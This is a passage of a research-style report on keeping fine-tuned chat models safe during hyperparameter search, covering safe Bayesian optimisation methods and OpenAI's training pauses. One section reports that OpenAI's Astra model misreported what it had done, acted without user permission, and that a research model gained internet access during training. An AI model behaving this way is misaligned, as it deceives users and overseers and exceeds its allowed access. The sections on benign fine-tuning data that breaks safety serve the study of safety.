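*DataRx* gives less reason to expect that careful settings will solve the problem. It tested learning rates of 2e-5 and 2e-4 on three models and seven tasks, including school mathematics and translation. The higher rate gave better accuracy but usually a larger loss of safety, and the size of the loss also depended on the task. At the higher rate, Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 14% of harmful prompts after training on translation, but to 31% after training on school mathematics. A learning rate that meets the floor for one task may therefore violate it for another.

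The Mistral model, which lost safety even at a learning rate of 2e-5, already gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of the prompts in one benchmark before any fine-tuning, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen. Only Qwen would have met a 90% safety floor on that benchmark before fine-tuning. A company using Mistral would have had no reason to expect any learning rate to meet the floor, and a safe search would have had no seed set (configurations already known to be feasible).

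A common precaution is to mix safety examples into the training data, but the choice of safety dataset can determine whether this makes the model safer. With one safety example for every 100 task examples, a random selection from the Aegis dataset reduced Llama 3's average rate of unsafe answers from 20% to 7.5%, while a random selection from BeaverTails raised it to 59%. Without a safety test, a developer who added the BeaverTails examples would have released a much less safe model than if they had added none.

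Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, tested something closer to a worst case by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmless-looking examples chosen because they damage safety. As the learning rate rose above 5e-5, the harmfulness of the model's answers increased and then levelled off. The researchers suggest a lower learning rate as a simple protection.

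In that experiment, harmfulness peaked at batches of 10 to 20 examples. Kim and colleagues found larger batches safer on the same model, but their smallest batch was 16, so they may have seen only the decline after the peak. When Guan and colleagues mixed a few of the damaging examples into a training set of 2,000, smaller batches were substantially more harmful. They warn that people with little computing power, who often have to use small batches, may face more risk.

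### Bad tuning or a real trade-off

These papers disagree about how to interpret the safety loss. Kim and colleagues argue that it usually comes from poor tuning "rather than inherent trade-offs", and their Dolly result supports this, because the better settings improved both safety and usefulness. *DataRx* reports that the settings people would choose for accuracy often damage safety. It disputes an earlier conclusion that well-meaning users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident, and suggests that this conclusion came from testing models with strong safety training at cautious learning rates.

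Both could be right. A poorly chosen recipe can lie well inside the Pareto front, where changing the settings can improve both accuracy and safety. The standard recipe on Dolly seems to have been inside the front, while the two learning rates in *DataRx* look more like points on it.

Kim and colleagues' results show signs of a trade-off between safety and usefulness. On Alpaca, the safest settings lowered usefulness. On a separate set of harmless prompts, the tuned versions of all three models scored 5 to 9 points lower than the standard versions, a loss the researchers acknowledge. They also tested a method that keeps a running average of the model's weights during training, which holds the model closer to its starting point. Raising the old average's share from 0.25 to 0.4 cut unsafe answers from 2.7% to zero, but usefulness fell from 4.33 to 3.29.

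The evidence for an unavoidable trade-off is also incomplete. *DataRx* compares two learning rates that differ by a factor of ten, and some rate between them might keep most of the accuracy with little of the damage. Its learning rates also aren't directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, who mostly adjusted all of a model's weights. *DataRx* used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so the same rate can change the model by a different amount. Kim and colleagues measured general usefulness, while *DataRx* measured accuracy on the trained task. Settling the question would require searching the settings of one model thoroughly on one task and finding the safest model at each level of accuracy.

 

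The answer mainly affects how much accuracy the search must give up for safety. If poor tuning causes most of the loss, a floor on the final choice will reduce accuracy only slightly. If the trade-off is real, a search for accuracy will keep moving towards violations, as the company's did. Neither answer is a reason to put a floor on offline trials. Kim and colleagues had to train unsafe models to learn which settings were unsafe, and a floor on every trial would have prevented the experiment.

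### OpenAI's held training run

OpenAI has applied safety requirements to the training of models whose training can affect the outside world. This resembles safety-constrained hyperparameter optimisation because both involve asking whether a training run is safe enough to start. OpenAI does not describe its requirements as hyperparameter optimisation, and its August announcement includes no numerical safety score or floor.

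OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, which is much like a safety floor on the final choice of model. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, which is closer to a floor on every trial.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment, meaning that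 a model acts as intended and responds to human oversight. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's stated reason was that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. This directly contradicts the premise that a trial affects nobody outside the experiment. The smaller runs help only if the large run behaves like them. Using a surrogate model requires a similar assumption about untried configurations.

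OpenAI reported that the precautions came at great cost and delayed its research, and many Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure environments. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored model activity.

In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, The Straits Times reported. Late in September OpenAI also proposed how developers should make a safety case for training a new model, meaning a documented argument, with evidence, that the training is safe enough to go ahead. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the proposal would be sufficient but thought that fully implementing it would be a large improvement on current practice.

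The same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user for permission. This is an example of a rule about the final choice, because the company applied it after training and testing the model.

By November, OpenAI's process included safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before wider release. The company also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and believes frontier models should train without live internet access.

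Cutting off internet access is an attempt to make training offline again, so that a bad run harms nobody. This works only if the containment holds, and OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on isolation alone. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

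## How SafeOpt searches without leaving the safe region

When a test after training would come too late to prevent harm, the search has to identify unsafe configurations before they are trained. SafeOpt starts from at least one configuration the user knows is feasible. It then moves outwards in steps small enough that each new configuration must also be feasible, provided SafeOpt's assumptions hold. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues proposed it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015) for problems such as choosing medical treatments, where a doctor cannot try a painful option just to learn about it.

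Stenger and colleagues call SafeOpt's way of identifying safe configurations the most popular. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) calculate the confidence bounds differently but keep most of SafeOpt's structure.

In the original version of SafeOpt, the objective also serves as the safety score. The company with the chat model measures performance and safety separately, so in its search f(x) is the accuracy and s(x) is the refusal rate.

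### What the user has to supply

SafeOpt needs a finite list of candidate configurations, a kernel for each surrogate model, the floor h, a seed set and a slope limit.

The search starts from the seed set S₀. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) write in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* that engineers can often get safe but poor starting values for a robot from a simulation or from what they know about the machine. In fine-tuning, a very low learning rate is a natural seed because it barely changes the model. This seed is safe only if the starting model meets the floor, which the Mistral model in *DataRx* did not.

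The slope limit L, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant, says how fast the safety score can change between configurations:

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here d is the distance between two configurations. For learning rates, a sensible distance is the difference between their base-10 logarithms, so one unit is a factor of ten, or a decade. A limit of 50 points per decade means the refusal rate changes by at most 50 points when the learning rate rises tenfold, and by at most 5 points over a tenth of a decade.

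In the company's log, refusals change fastest between D and E, where they fall by 14 points over 0.30 decades, or about 47 points per decade. A limit of 50 is therefore just high enough, at least for the five models in the log. But the company could calculate that only by training D and E, which it now wants to avoid.

### One round of the search

Each round of SafeOpt has five steps:

1. Compute confidence bounds for every candidate from the surrogate models, as μ(x) ± βσ(x). Keep the tightest bounds found so far, so that the lower bound l(x) never falls and the upper bound u(x) never rises. For a seed, the lower bound on the safety score starts at h.
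2. Extend the safe set. A candidate x′ belongs to it if some x already in the safe set satisfies lₛ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Mark the possible maximisers, which are the safe configurations that could still turn out to be the best. These satisfy u_f(x) ≥ the highest l_f in the safe set.
4. Mark the expanders, which are the safe configurations where a good result could enlarge the safe set. For an expander x, some x′ outside the safe set satisfies uₛ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
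5. Among the maximisers and expanders, train a model at the configuration with the widest interval between its bounds. Add the results to the record and return to step 1.

The subscripts show which function the bounds belong to. Step 2 is pessimistic. It takes the lowest plausible score at a safe configuration, subtracts the largest fall that the slope limit allows, and checks whether the result is still at or above the floor. Step 4 makes the same calculation with the highest plausible score, because it only looks for places where a trial might be useful. A trial at an expander may score too low to enlarge the safe set.

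Many safe configurations are neither maximisers nor expanders. They are clearly worse than the best one found and too far from the edge of the safe set to extend it, so SafeOpt runs no more trials on them. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the search usually explores the edge at first, since uncertainty is greatest there. Later it alternates between the edge and the most promising configurations.

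A simpler rule is to always try the safe configuration with the highest upper bound on the objective. Sui and colleagues compared this rule, which they call Safe-UCB, with SafeOpt on 100 random functions over a 50-by-50 grid, with 100 trials per search. SafeOpt found better points on average. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it skipped poor configurations just above the safety floor, even where testing them would have expanded the safe region.

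The search can stop when no maximiser or expander has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy ε. It then returns the safe configuration with the highest lower bound on the objective.

### From B towards C

Suppose the company starts with B alone, at a learning rate of 2e-5. B refused 95% of the harmful prompts, and its lower bound is 94%, which is 4 points above the floor. With a slope limit of 50 points per decade, SafeOpt can safely raise the learning rate by up to 4/50 = 0.08 decades, to 2.4e-5.

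The refusal rate actually falls by only about 10 points per decade between B and C, so at the new learning rate it is 0.8 points lower than at B. If the lower bound is again one point below the true rate, the margin is now 3.2 points, which allows a step of 0.064 decades. Each trial at the edge reduces both the margin and the next step by a fifth.

| Trials after B | Highest learning rate tried | Lower bound on refusal rate (%) | Next step allowed (decades) |
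|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00e-5 | 94.0 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 2.40e-5 | 93.2 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 2.79e-5 | 92.6 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 3.71e-5 | 91.3 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 4.55e-5 | 90.4 | 0.009 |

After ten trials the margin is about 0.43 points, and the next step would raise the learning rate by only 2%. All the later steps together cannot raise it above about 5e-5, the learning rate of C, so the search never trains D, at 1e-4, or E.

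The ordinary search reached C on its third trial, and the company released that model. If accuracy rises evenly between B and C, SafeOpt's best model after ten further trials is about 70.5% accurate, half a percentage point below C. With SafeOpt, the company therefore loses very little accuracy but trains many more models, most of them nearly identical.

The table is also optimistic because it assumes that every trial moves towards higher learning rates. SafeOpt isn't told in advance which direction is safer, and lower learning rates can also extend the safe set, so it would use some trials to move towards A, where the models are safe but less accurate.

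The list of candidate learning rates has to be finer than the steps the search can take. If it contained only the five original learning rates, the search could never leave B, because B's nearest neighbour is 0.30 decades away and the first step is 0.08. This becomes a problem with several hyperparameters, because a list with 100 values for each of four hyperparameters has 100 million entries.

The lower bound also depends on the size of the safety test. To keep the bound at 94% while setting it 1.96 standard errors below the measurement, the company would need about 1,800 prompts, compared with AdvBench's 520.

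### The best configuration the search can reach

Even a perfect safe search can't promise to find the best feasible configuration. It can promise only the best one that it can reach through a chain of justified steps from the seed set. Sui and colleagues define one such step with an operator on sets:

R_ε(S) = S and every x′ for which s(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in S

This set contains the configurations that one could prove safe after measuring the safety score everywhere in S to within ε. Repeating the operation until it adds no new configurations gives the reachable set. The reachable optimum is the configuration in that set with the highest objective value.

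In the company's example, the lower bound is one percentage point below the true refusal rate, so ε is 1 and the reachable set ends near 5e-5. With exact measurements, the set would end at about 5.5e-5, where the refusal rate drops to 90% if it falls evenly between C and D. No feasible learning rate in the log is higher than that, so the reachable optimum is close to the true one.

It can be much worse when the feasible configurations form separate regions. Suppose the company tunes the batch size of a model that, like the one Guan and colleagues tested, is least safe at medium batch sizes. The results here are invented:

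| Batch size | Task accuracy (%) | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66 | 96 |
| 8 | 68 | 92 |
| 16 | 69 | 85 |
| 32 | 71 | 93 |
| 64 | 73 | 97 |

A search that starts at a batch size of 4 can increase it to slightly above 8, but it has to stop before the refusal rate drops below 90%. It returns a model with roughly 68% accuracy. The best feasible model, at a batch size of 64, has 73% accuracy and is also safer than any model the search has tried.

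If the slope limit is correct, more trials wouldn't help SafeOpt cross the gap, because any margin large enough to justify trying a batch size of 32 would also justify trying 16, which is closer but unsafe. A single violation at 16 wouldn't justify trying 32 either, but a constrained search could try 32 or 64 directly.

If the company already had a safe model trained with large batches, it could add that model as a seed on the other side of the gap. The search might also get around the gap by varying a second hyperparameter. If a batch size of 16 is safe at a lower learning rate, the search could lower the learning rate, increase the batch size and then raise the learning rate again. This takes more trials, and there may be no safe path around the gap.

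A gap can contain only safe configurations. If the refusal rate fell to 90.3% at a batch size of 16 and the company could measure it only to within half a point, every configuration would be safe, but SafeOpt couldn't prove it.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Sui and colleagues prove their theorem for the original version, in which f is both the objective and the safety score. It assumes the following:

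- The list of candidates is finite.
- f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the user knows L.
- The squared norm of f, a measure of its roughness relative to the kernel, is at most B, and the user knows B.
- The noise in each measurement has a mean of zero whatever happened in earlier trials, and its size never exceeds a known limit.
- The seed set contains at least one configuration, and all its configurations are at or above the floor.
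- The multiplier in the confidence bounds follows the formula β² = 2B + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ), where t is the number of the trial and γₜ is the most information that t measurements could give about f.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, two things are true together. Every trial is feasible, however long the search runs. And from trial t* onwards, the configuration that SafeOpt would return is within ε of the reachable optimum. The number t* is the smallest t for which

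t / (β² γₜ) ≥ C (n + 1) / ε²

where n is the number of configurations in the reachable set for exact measurements and C is a constant that depends on the noise. Since β and γₜ don't fall as the search continues, halving ε makes this bound on the number of trials at least four times as large.

The safety part of the proof uses induction. Suppose the confidence bounds contain the true values at every candidate in every round. If x is safe and step 2 uses it to admit x′, then s(x′) ≥ s(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ lₛ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, so x′ is also safe. The seeds are safe by assumption, so every configuration admitted later is safe too. The formula for β keeps the probability that the bounds ever fail to at most δ, so this holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

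Sui and colleagues also show that repeated trials keep narrowing the widest interval among the expanders and maximisers. Once every expander's interval is narrower than ε, either the next trial enlarges the safe set or the search has already found everything it can reach to within ε. The same argument applied to the maximisers shows that one of the safe configurations is close to the best.

The bound B is the hardest assumption to picture. It limits how abruptly the function can change, in units that depend on the kernel. With the kernel from the earlier example, a curve that rises 5 points above the prior mean at one learning rate can have a squared norm as low as 0.7. If the curve also falls 5 points below the mean a tenth of a decade away, its squared norm must be at least 70. A company has no obvious way to measure B.

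The formula for β is also extremely conservative. On the tenth trial, with δ at 0.05 and both B and γₜ set to 1, it gives a multiplier of about 211, compared with the 1.96 used earlier. With a standard deviation of half a point, the lower bound would be more than 100 points below the prediction, so no refusal rate could pass.

A later formula gives much tighter bounds:

β = B + σ √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

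Here σ describes the noise and B is a bound on the norm itself. With the same δ and the other quantities set to 1, the multiplier is about 4.2. This version also allows unbounded noise, as long as large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications set the multiplier to a constant such as 2 or 3. This shortcut removes SafeOpt's formal guarantee, according to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024).

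### Several safety scores

A robot controller can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot a limit, so good performance doesn't prove the controller is safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore extended SafeOpt to handle any number of safety scores separate from the objective. They call the result SafeOpt-MC, for multiple constraints.

Each score has its own confidence bounds, and a configuration enters the safe set only if it passes the test in step 2 for every score. The strictest score therefore determines how far the search can go. Suppose the company also measures the share of answers that reveal no private data, with a floor of 99%. If B's lower bound on this score is 99.5% and the slope limit is 10 points per decade, the search can move only 0.05 decades from B. The first trial can then go no higher than 2.24e-5, although the refusal rate alone would have allowed 2.4e-5.

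SafeOpt-MC chooses the configuration with the widest interval for any of the functions, including the objective. This works poorly when the functions have different scales. If the company's objective were a customer rating from 1 to 5, its intervals would nearly always be narrower than those for a refusal rate in percentage points, so the search would rarely choose a configuration to learn more about customer ratings. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data, or dividing each interval's width by its function's expected variation before comparing them.

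The theorem also holds with several scores, with a single probability of 1 − δ covering all scores and trials together. Its bound on the number of trials gets larger because each extra score adds another function to learn.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also allow for conditions that affect the results but that the search does not choose. One such condition is the task, if the company fine-tunes the same model for several. The kernel can then multiply the similarity between two configurations by the similarity between two tasks, so that trials on translation also provide evidence about mathematics. SafeOpt-MC still needs at least one known safe configuration for every task. The assumed similarity between tasks matters a great deal, since a learning rate safe for one may not be safe for another.

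### StageOpt

SafeOpt switches between expanding the safe set and looking for the best configuration inside it, whereas StageOpt expands the set first and then searches it. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues designed StageOpt for problems where the objective and the safety scores are very different kinds of measurement (*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, 2018).

In the first stage, StageOpt tries only expanders, again choosing the one with the widest interval. In the second, it optimises the objective and can use any standard acquisition function, such as the upper confidence bound or expected improvement. The safety guarantee covers the first stage, and the second stays inside the safe set that the first established.

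In simulations with 100 trials per search, StageOpt's first stage ended when the safe set had not grown for ten trials, or after 80 trials at the latest. StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good configurations sooner. The safety scores varied only a tenth as much as the objective, which favours StageOpt because SafeOpt tends to focus on whichever function varies most unless the confidence intervals are rescaled.

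Separate stages are useful when measuring safety takes less work than running the full trial. For example, a doctor can use the first stage to ask a patient only whether a treatment is comfortable. A company tuning a chat model would save little work this way, because it has to train the model before it can measure either refusals or accuracy. The first stage also ignores accuracy, so it would keep exploring very low learning rates even after they had clearly produced poor models.

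### Searching without a slope limit

The slope limit repeats information that the surrogate model already contains, since the kernel also describes how quickly the safety score can change. Sui and colleagues therefore suggested a version of SafeOpt that drops it, and Berkenkamp and colleagues used this version in their quadrotor experiments. A configuration belongs to the safe set if it is a seed or if its own lower confidence bound reaches the floor:

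μₛ(x) − βσₛ(x) ≥ h

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses the same test in its description of SafeOpt-MC.

The change lets the company's search take much larger steps. Suppose the kernel is the one from the earlier example, the prior mean is 95, β is 1.96 and there is enough measurement noise to put B's lower bound at 94. The first step can then be about 0.22 decades, up to 3.3e-5. If the model trained there refuses 92.8% of harmful prompts, as the trend between B and C implies, the second step can go to about 4.4e-5. Under the slope limit of 50, the search needs nine trials to get that far.

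The company gets this speed by relying on its kernel's assumptions. A slope limit of 50 allows for a fall near B as steep as the one between D and E, whereas under the kernel such a fall is very unlikely. In this example, the kernel's assumptions happen to be correct between B and C.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the search stays safe without a slope limit if the confidence bounds hold. Without the limit, however, they could not easily prove that the search explores everything it can safely reach. Finding expanders also takes more computation, because the program must add an imaginary good result at each safe configuration, refit the surrogate model and count how many other configurations would become safe.

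*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* also drops the expanders. It uses the surrogate model directly to choose the safe trial that should provide the most information about which other configurations are safe. It doesn't need a finite list of candidates, so it avoids the list of 100 million entries.

### When safety changes in one direction

Many trials in a safe search enlarge the safe set but have no chance of finding a better model. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) reduces the number of such trials by assuming that risk always rises with one particular variable. Its main example is drug dose, since toxicity often increases with dose.

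The learning rate could play this role for the company. Suppose that for every batch size, the share of unsafe answers rises with the learning rate and the lowest learning rate is always safe. The safe learning rates for each batch size then form a single range that begins at the lowest one. Gaps no longer matter, because the search has a safe starting point for every batch size and can reach a batch size of 64 without passing through 16. The algorithm, M-SafeOpt, can therefore aim for the best feasible configuration overall.

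It also skips expanding the safe region where even an optimistic estimate is no better than the best result so far. For example, if a batch size clearly gives poor accuracy, it would stop looking for the highest safe learning rate at that batch size.

Studies of fine-tuning make it plausible that risk rises with the learning rate, but they do not establish it. M-SafeOpt also needs a lower bound on how fast the risk rises, and in Guan and colleagues' experiment harmfulness levelled off at high learning rates. A company could keep the search below those rates if it knew where the levelling off began. The number of epochs would be a worse hyperparameter to search over, because its effect on safety differed in direction between studies. Losalka and Scarlett tested their algorithms only on artificial functions.

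### How many trials safety costs

None of the experiments with SafeOpt, SafeOpt-MC, StageOpt or M-SafeOpt in these four papers tuned a machine learning model. They used artificial functions, film ratings, electrical stimulation of the spinal cord and the controllers of a small quadrotor. How many extra training runs SafeOpt would need for a real language model is therefore unknown, but some of the experiments show how much the safety constraint hindered the search in these other settings.

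The film test used 1,682 films and ratings from 943 people. Each algorithm recommended films to one user at a time and learned from the ratings. The floor was the average rating in the dataset. For one user, the only seed was *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt first recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, and the user rated all four above the floor. A search without a floor recommended more varied films, and its fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was rated below the floor. Over 300 recommendations, that search covered nearly all the films SafeOpt could have reached, but its average rating was lower than SafeOpt's.

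On the artificial functions, the search without a floor found points that were better on average than the reachable optimum. SafeOpt could not have matched these results with any number of trials, because the better points lay outside the region it could prove safe.

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues also tried to make constrained expected improvement as safe as SafeOpt. To keep the chance of any violation in 100 trials to at most 10%, they allowed each trial a risk of only 0.1%. This limit restricted the constrained search so much that it failed to find the best point, while SafeOpt and StageOpt both did well. If every trial has to be safe, an algorithm designed for safety can need fewer trials than a constrained search with a stricter risk limit.

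Learning the full extent of a safe region can still take a long time. In a clinical test of StageOpt with one patient, it took 300 to 400 trials for the physicians to become confident that the search had found the whole safe region.

The most direct comparison of safe and constrained search comes from *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020), which tuned two settings of a motor controller. After 50 trials, SafeOpt's best settings were worse than those from constrained Bayesian optimisation, even when SafeOpt started from better initial settings. One version of SafeOpt, which adjusted its kernel to the data during the search, violated the constraint five times, more often than the constrained search, because SafeOpt is designed to run trials near the edge of the safe region. With a fixed kernel, SafeOpt had no violations but improved more slowly.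 For the real machine, the researchers chose constrained Bayesian optimisation and added separate safety measures.

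## What happens when the guarantee's assumptions are wrong

If the company gives SafeOpt a slope limit that is too low, even the first trial can be unsafe. If the company enters 5 points per decade instead of 50, for example, B's lower bound of 94% is 4 points above the floor, so SafeOpt can raise the learning rate by 4/5 = 0.8 decades in one step, from 2e-5 to 1.26e-4. If refusals fall evenly between D and E, the model trained at that rate refuses about 79% of harmful prompts, 11 points below the floor.

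More violations can follow, because in SafeOpt as Fiedler and colleagues present it, a configuration that enters the safe set never leaves it. The first step admitted every candidate up to 1.26e-4, including D, which refuses only 84%. D still counts as safe after the bad result, so SafeOpt could train it next.

A wrong limit can also go unnoticed. A limit of 20 is less than half the true slope between D and E, but the search still trains no unsafe model. Refusals fall by only about 10 points per decade between B and C, so the search uses up its safety margin before it reaches the steep part. It also gets nearly as far in three trials as it did in ten with a limit of 50. In this example, the first step becomes unsafe only at limits below about 9. A company that had used 20 several times without a violation might conclude that 20 was correct, and then use it for a task where refusals fall sooner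 and faster.

If the limit is set far too high, the search remains safe but takes steps too small to be useful. At 500 points per decade, the first step raises the learning rate by less than 2%.

### Guessing the function norm

SafeOpt's theorem also needs a bound on the norm of the safety function, which, unlike the slope limit, has no plain meaning. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive this bound from what someone would realistically know about a practical problem. It can't be found by trial and error either, because the trials would have to be safe before the bound was known.

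Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when programmers fix β at a constant instead. They drew 100 random functions with one input and a norm of 10, and generated 10,000 noisy datasets from each. With β at 2, the bounds failed to contain the whole function in 27% of cases on average. The failure rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

They then ran each search 10,000 times on every function, starting from two safe points. Besides SafeOpt with β at 2, they tested Real-β-SafeOpt, which calculates β from a valid formula and therefore needs the norm. They set its allowed chance of failure to 1%. The last row of the table shows the results for LoSBO, their replacement algorithm.

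| Search | Runs with a violation, average (%) | Runs with a violation, worst function (%) | Searches that never started (%) | Final performance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 1.93 | 88.75 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm too low (2.5) | 0.859 | 13.38 | 3.16 | 88.76 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, correct norm (10) | 0 | 0 | 30.40 | 82.45 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm too high (20) | 0 | 0 | 68.34 | 76.69 |
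| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 90.90 |

When the norm was too low, the violation rate on the worst function was 13 times what the user had allowed, even though the average rate was still under 1%. The worst case matters because the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and a company tuning one model has only one function.

The correct norm prevented violations, but nearly a third of the searches never started. Wide confidence bounds can make it impossible to show that any trial beyond the seeds is safe. Doubling the norm raised the share of searches that never started to two thirds, so a user who overestimates the norm to be careful may get no search.

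### A kernel that is too smooth

The user also has to choose the kernel. Its most important setting is usually the length scale, the distance over which scores are expected to stay similar. When Fiedler and colleagues set it four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt began to violate the floor. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs but in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, since the worst function's violation rate can't be below the average, but either rate would be unacceptable in an algorithm meant to prevent violations. A length scale that was too short made the search perform worse. Using a different family of kernel with the correct length scale made almost no difference.

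In the chat model example, a long length scale can cause a violation. Suppose the company has trained A, B and C, measured their refusal rates exactly, and uses the version of SafeOpt without a slope limit. With the original length scale of half a decade, the surrogate model's standard deviation at a learning rate of 6e-5 is 0.45 points and the lower bound is 89.8%, so SafeOpt rejects that learning rate. With a length scale of two decades, the standard deviation drops to 0.01 points and the lower bound rises to 90.2%. SafeOpt can then train a model there, even though its true refusal rate is about 89%. The three results lie almost on a straight line, and a kernel this smooth gives almost no probability to a bend in that line.

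### LoSBO: safety without the surrogate model

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, takes the surrogate model out of the safety decision. After a trial at x with a measured safety score y, it adds to the safe set every configuration x′ for which

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The true score at x is at least y − E, and the slope limit says that the score at x′ can be at most L · d(x, x′) lower, so x′ must be feasible. The argument involves no probabilities. If L and E are correct and the seeds are safe, no trial ever violates the floor. The surrogate model still chooses among the safe trials, so a bad kernel can slow the search down but can't make it unsafe.

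LoSBO had no violations and the best final performance in the table. But the researchers could compute a slightly conservative slope limit from the test functions, which a real user can't do. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving the limit from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. Fine-tuning has no obvious physical law to derive it from. A company could use a smaller model as its simulation, but the limit would carry over only if the larger model's refusals fell no faster than the smaller model's. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will find the reachable optimum. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly in some unusual cases, though they saw none.

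The noise bound is also hard to set for refusal rates. On 520 prompts, B's measured rate has a standard error of about one point, but an unlucky sample could in principle be off by much more. If the company sets E at 3 points, B's margin is 2 points and the first step is 0.04 decades, half as long as before. Repeating a trial doesn't reduce E. With typical measurements, the search would stop near 3.2e-5, well short of C.

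### Learning the kernel from earlier tasks

A team could still rely on the surrogate model for safety but use data to choose a better one. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) learn the prior mean and the kernel from earlier, related tasks, such as tuning the same robot under different conditions. Neural networks represent both, and the training method pulls them towards an ordinary Gaussian process to prevent overconfidence when data is scarce. The researchers choose the settings of that ordinary process so that its confidence intervals are as narrow as possible while still containing the true scores often enough.

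The method assumes that the earlier tasks are representative of the new one, which may not hold for fine-tuning. *DataRx* found that the same learning rate damaged safety much more on school mathematics than on translation, so a prior learned from translation tasks could seriously underestimate the risk of the mathematics task.

Rothfuss and colleagues report that learned priors made safe searches faster without compromising safety, both on benchmark functions and on a high-precision motion system. This result is encouraging for machines that change little between tasks. However, *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* points out that the approach has no formal safety guarantee.

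### SAFE-BOCP: accepting a violation rate

That paper's own algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, sets β from a running tally of excess violations. A fallback makes its guarantee independent of the kernel. When the tally reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the safe set shrinks to the seed set. The next trial then repeats a known safe configuration, and the tally falls. This limits the number of violations the surrogate model can cause, however bad it is.

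For short searches, the algorithm must target a violation rate well below the user's limit, because a few early violations could otherwise push the rate over it. With 20 trials, a limit of 10%, an adjustment speed η of 2 and a tally that starts at zero, the internal target is 2.6%.

The fallback would be expensive, because the company would have to pay for a full training run just to retrain A. It also shows a weakness in any rule about the fraction of safe trials, since a company can always lower its violation rate by retraining A.

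SAFE-BOCP still needs a safe seed and either exact safety measurements or a known limit on how often large errors occur. If the measurements are noisy, it counts a trial as a violation unless the result exceeds the floor by a margin. For 25 trials, 90% reliability and normally distributed noise, the margin is about 2.6 standard errors, or more than 3 percentage points on a test with 520 prompts. C, measured at 91%, would count as a violation.

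One test used artificial functions with one input, with results averaged over 1,000 experiments. With the kernel's length scale set three times too long, SafeOpt, which aims for no violations, had a violation rate above 30% for a significant part of a 50-trial search. SAFE-BOCP, with its limit set at 30%, stayed within that limit throughout and came closer to the best possible value, reaching 97.5% of it compared with SafeOpt's 94.5%.

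With the correct kernel and a high enough norm, SafeOpt had no violations. It reached about 83% of the best possible value after 20 trials, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP with a 10% limit, so a user who trusts SafeOpt's assumptions would gain little by switching to SAFE-BOCP. In a separate test with the wrong kernel, SafeOpt met its safety requirement only when the measurements were very noisy, because noise widens its confidence bounds.

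### Simulating the noise or the whole function

SafeOpt's usual confidence bounds require large measurement errors to be at least as rare as under a normal distribution. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* replaces this requirement with simulation. A program draws many errors from the user's model of the noise, takes the largest as a bound and uses that bound to build the confidence intervals. With the settings in the paper's experiments and a single safety function, this takes 71 draws at the first trial and 114 at the tenth. The draws are usually quick because they involve no new trials.

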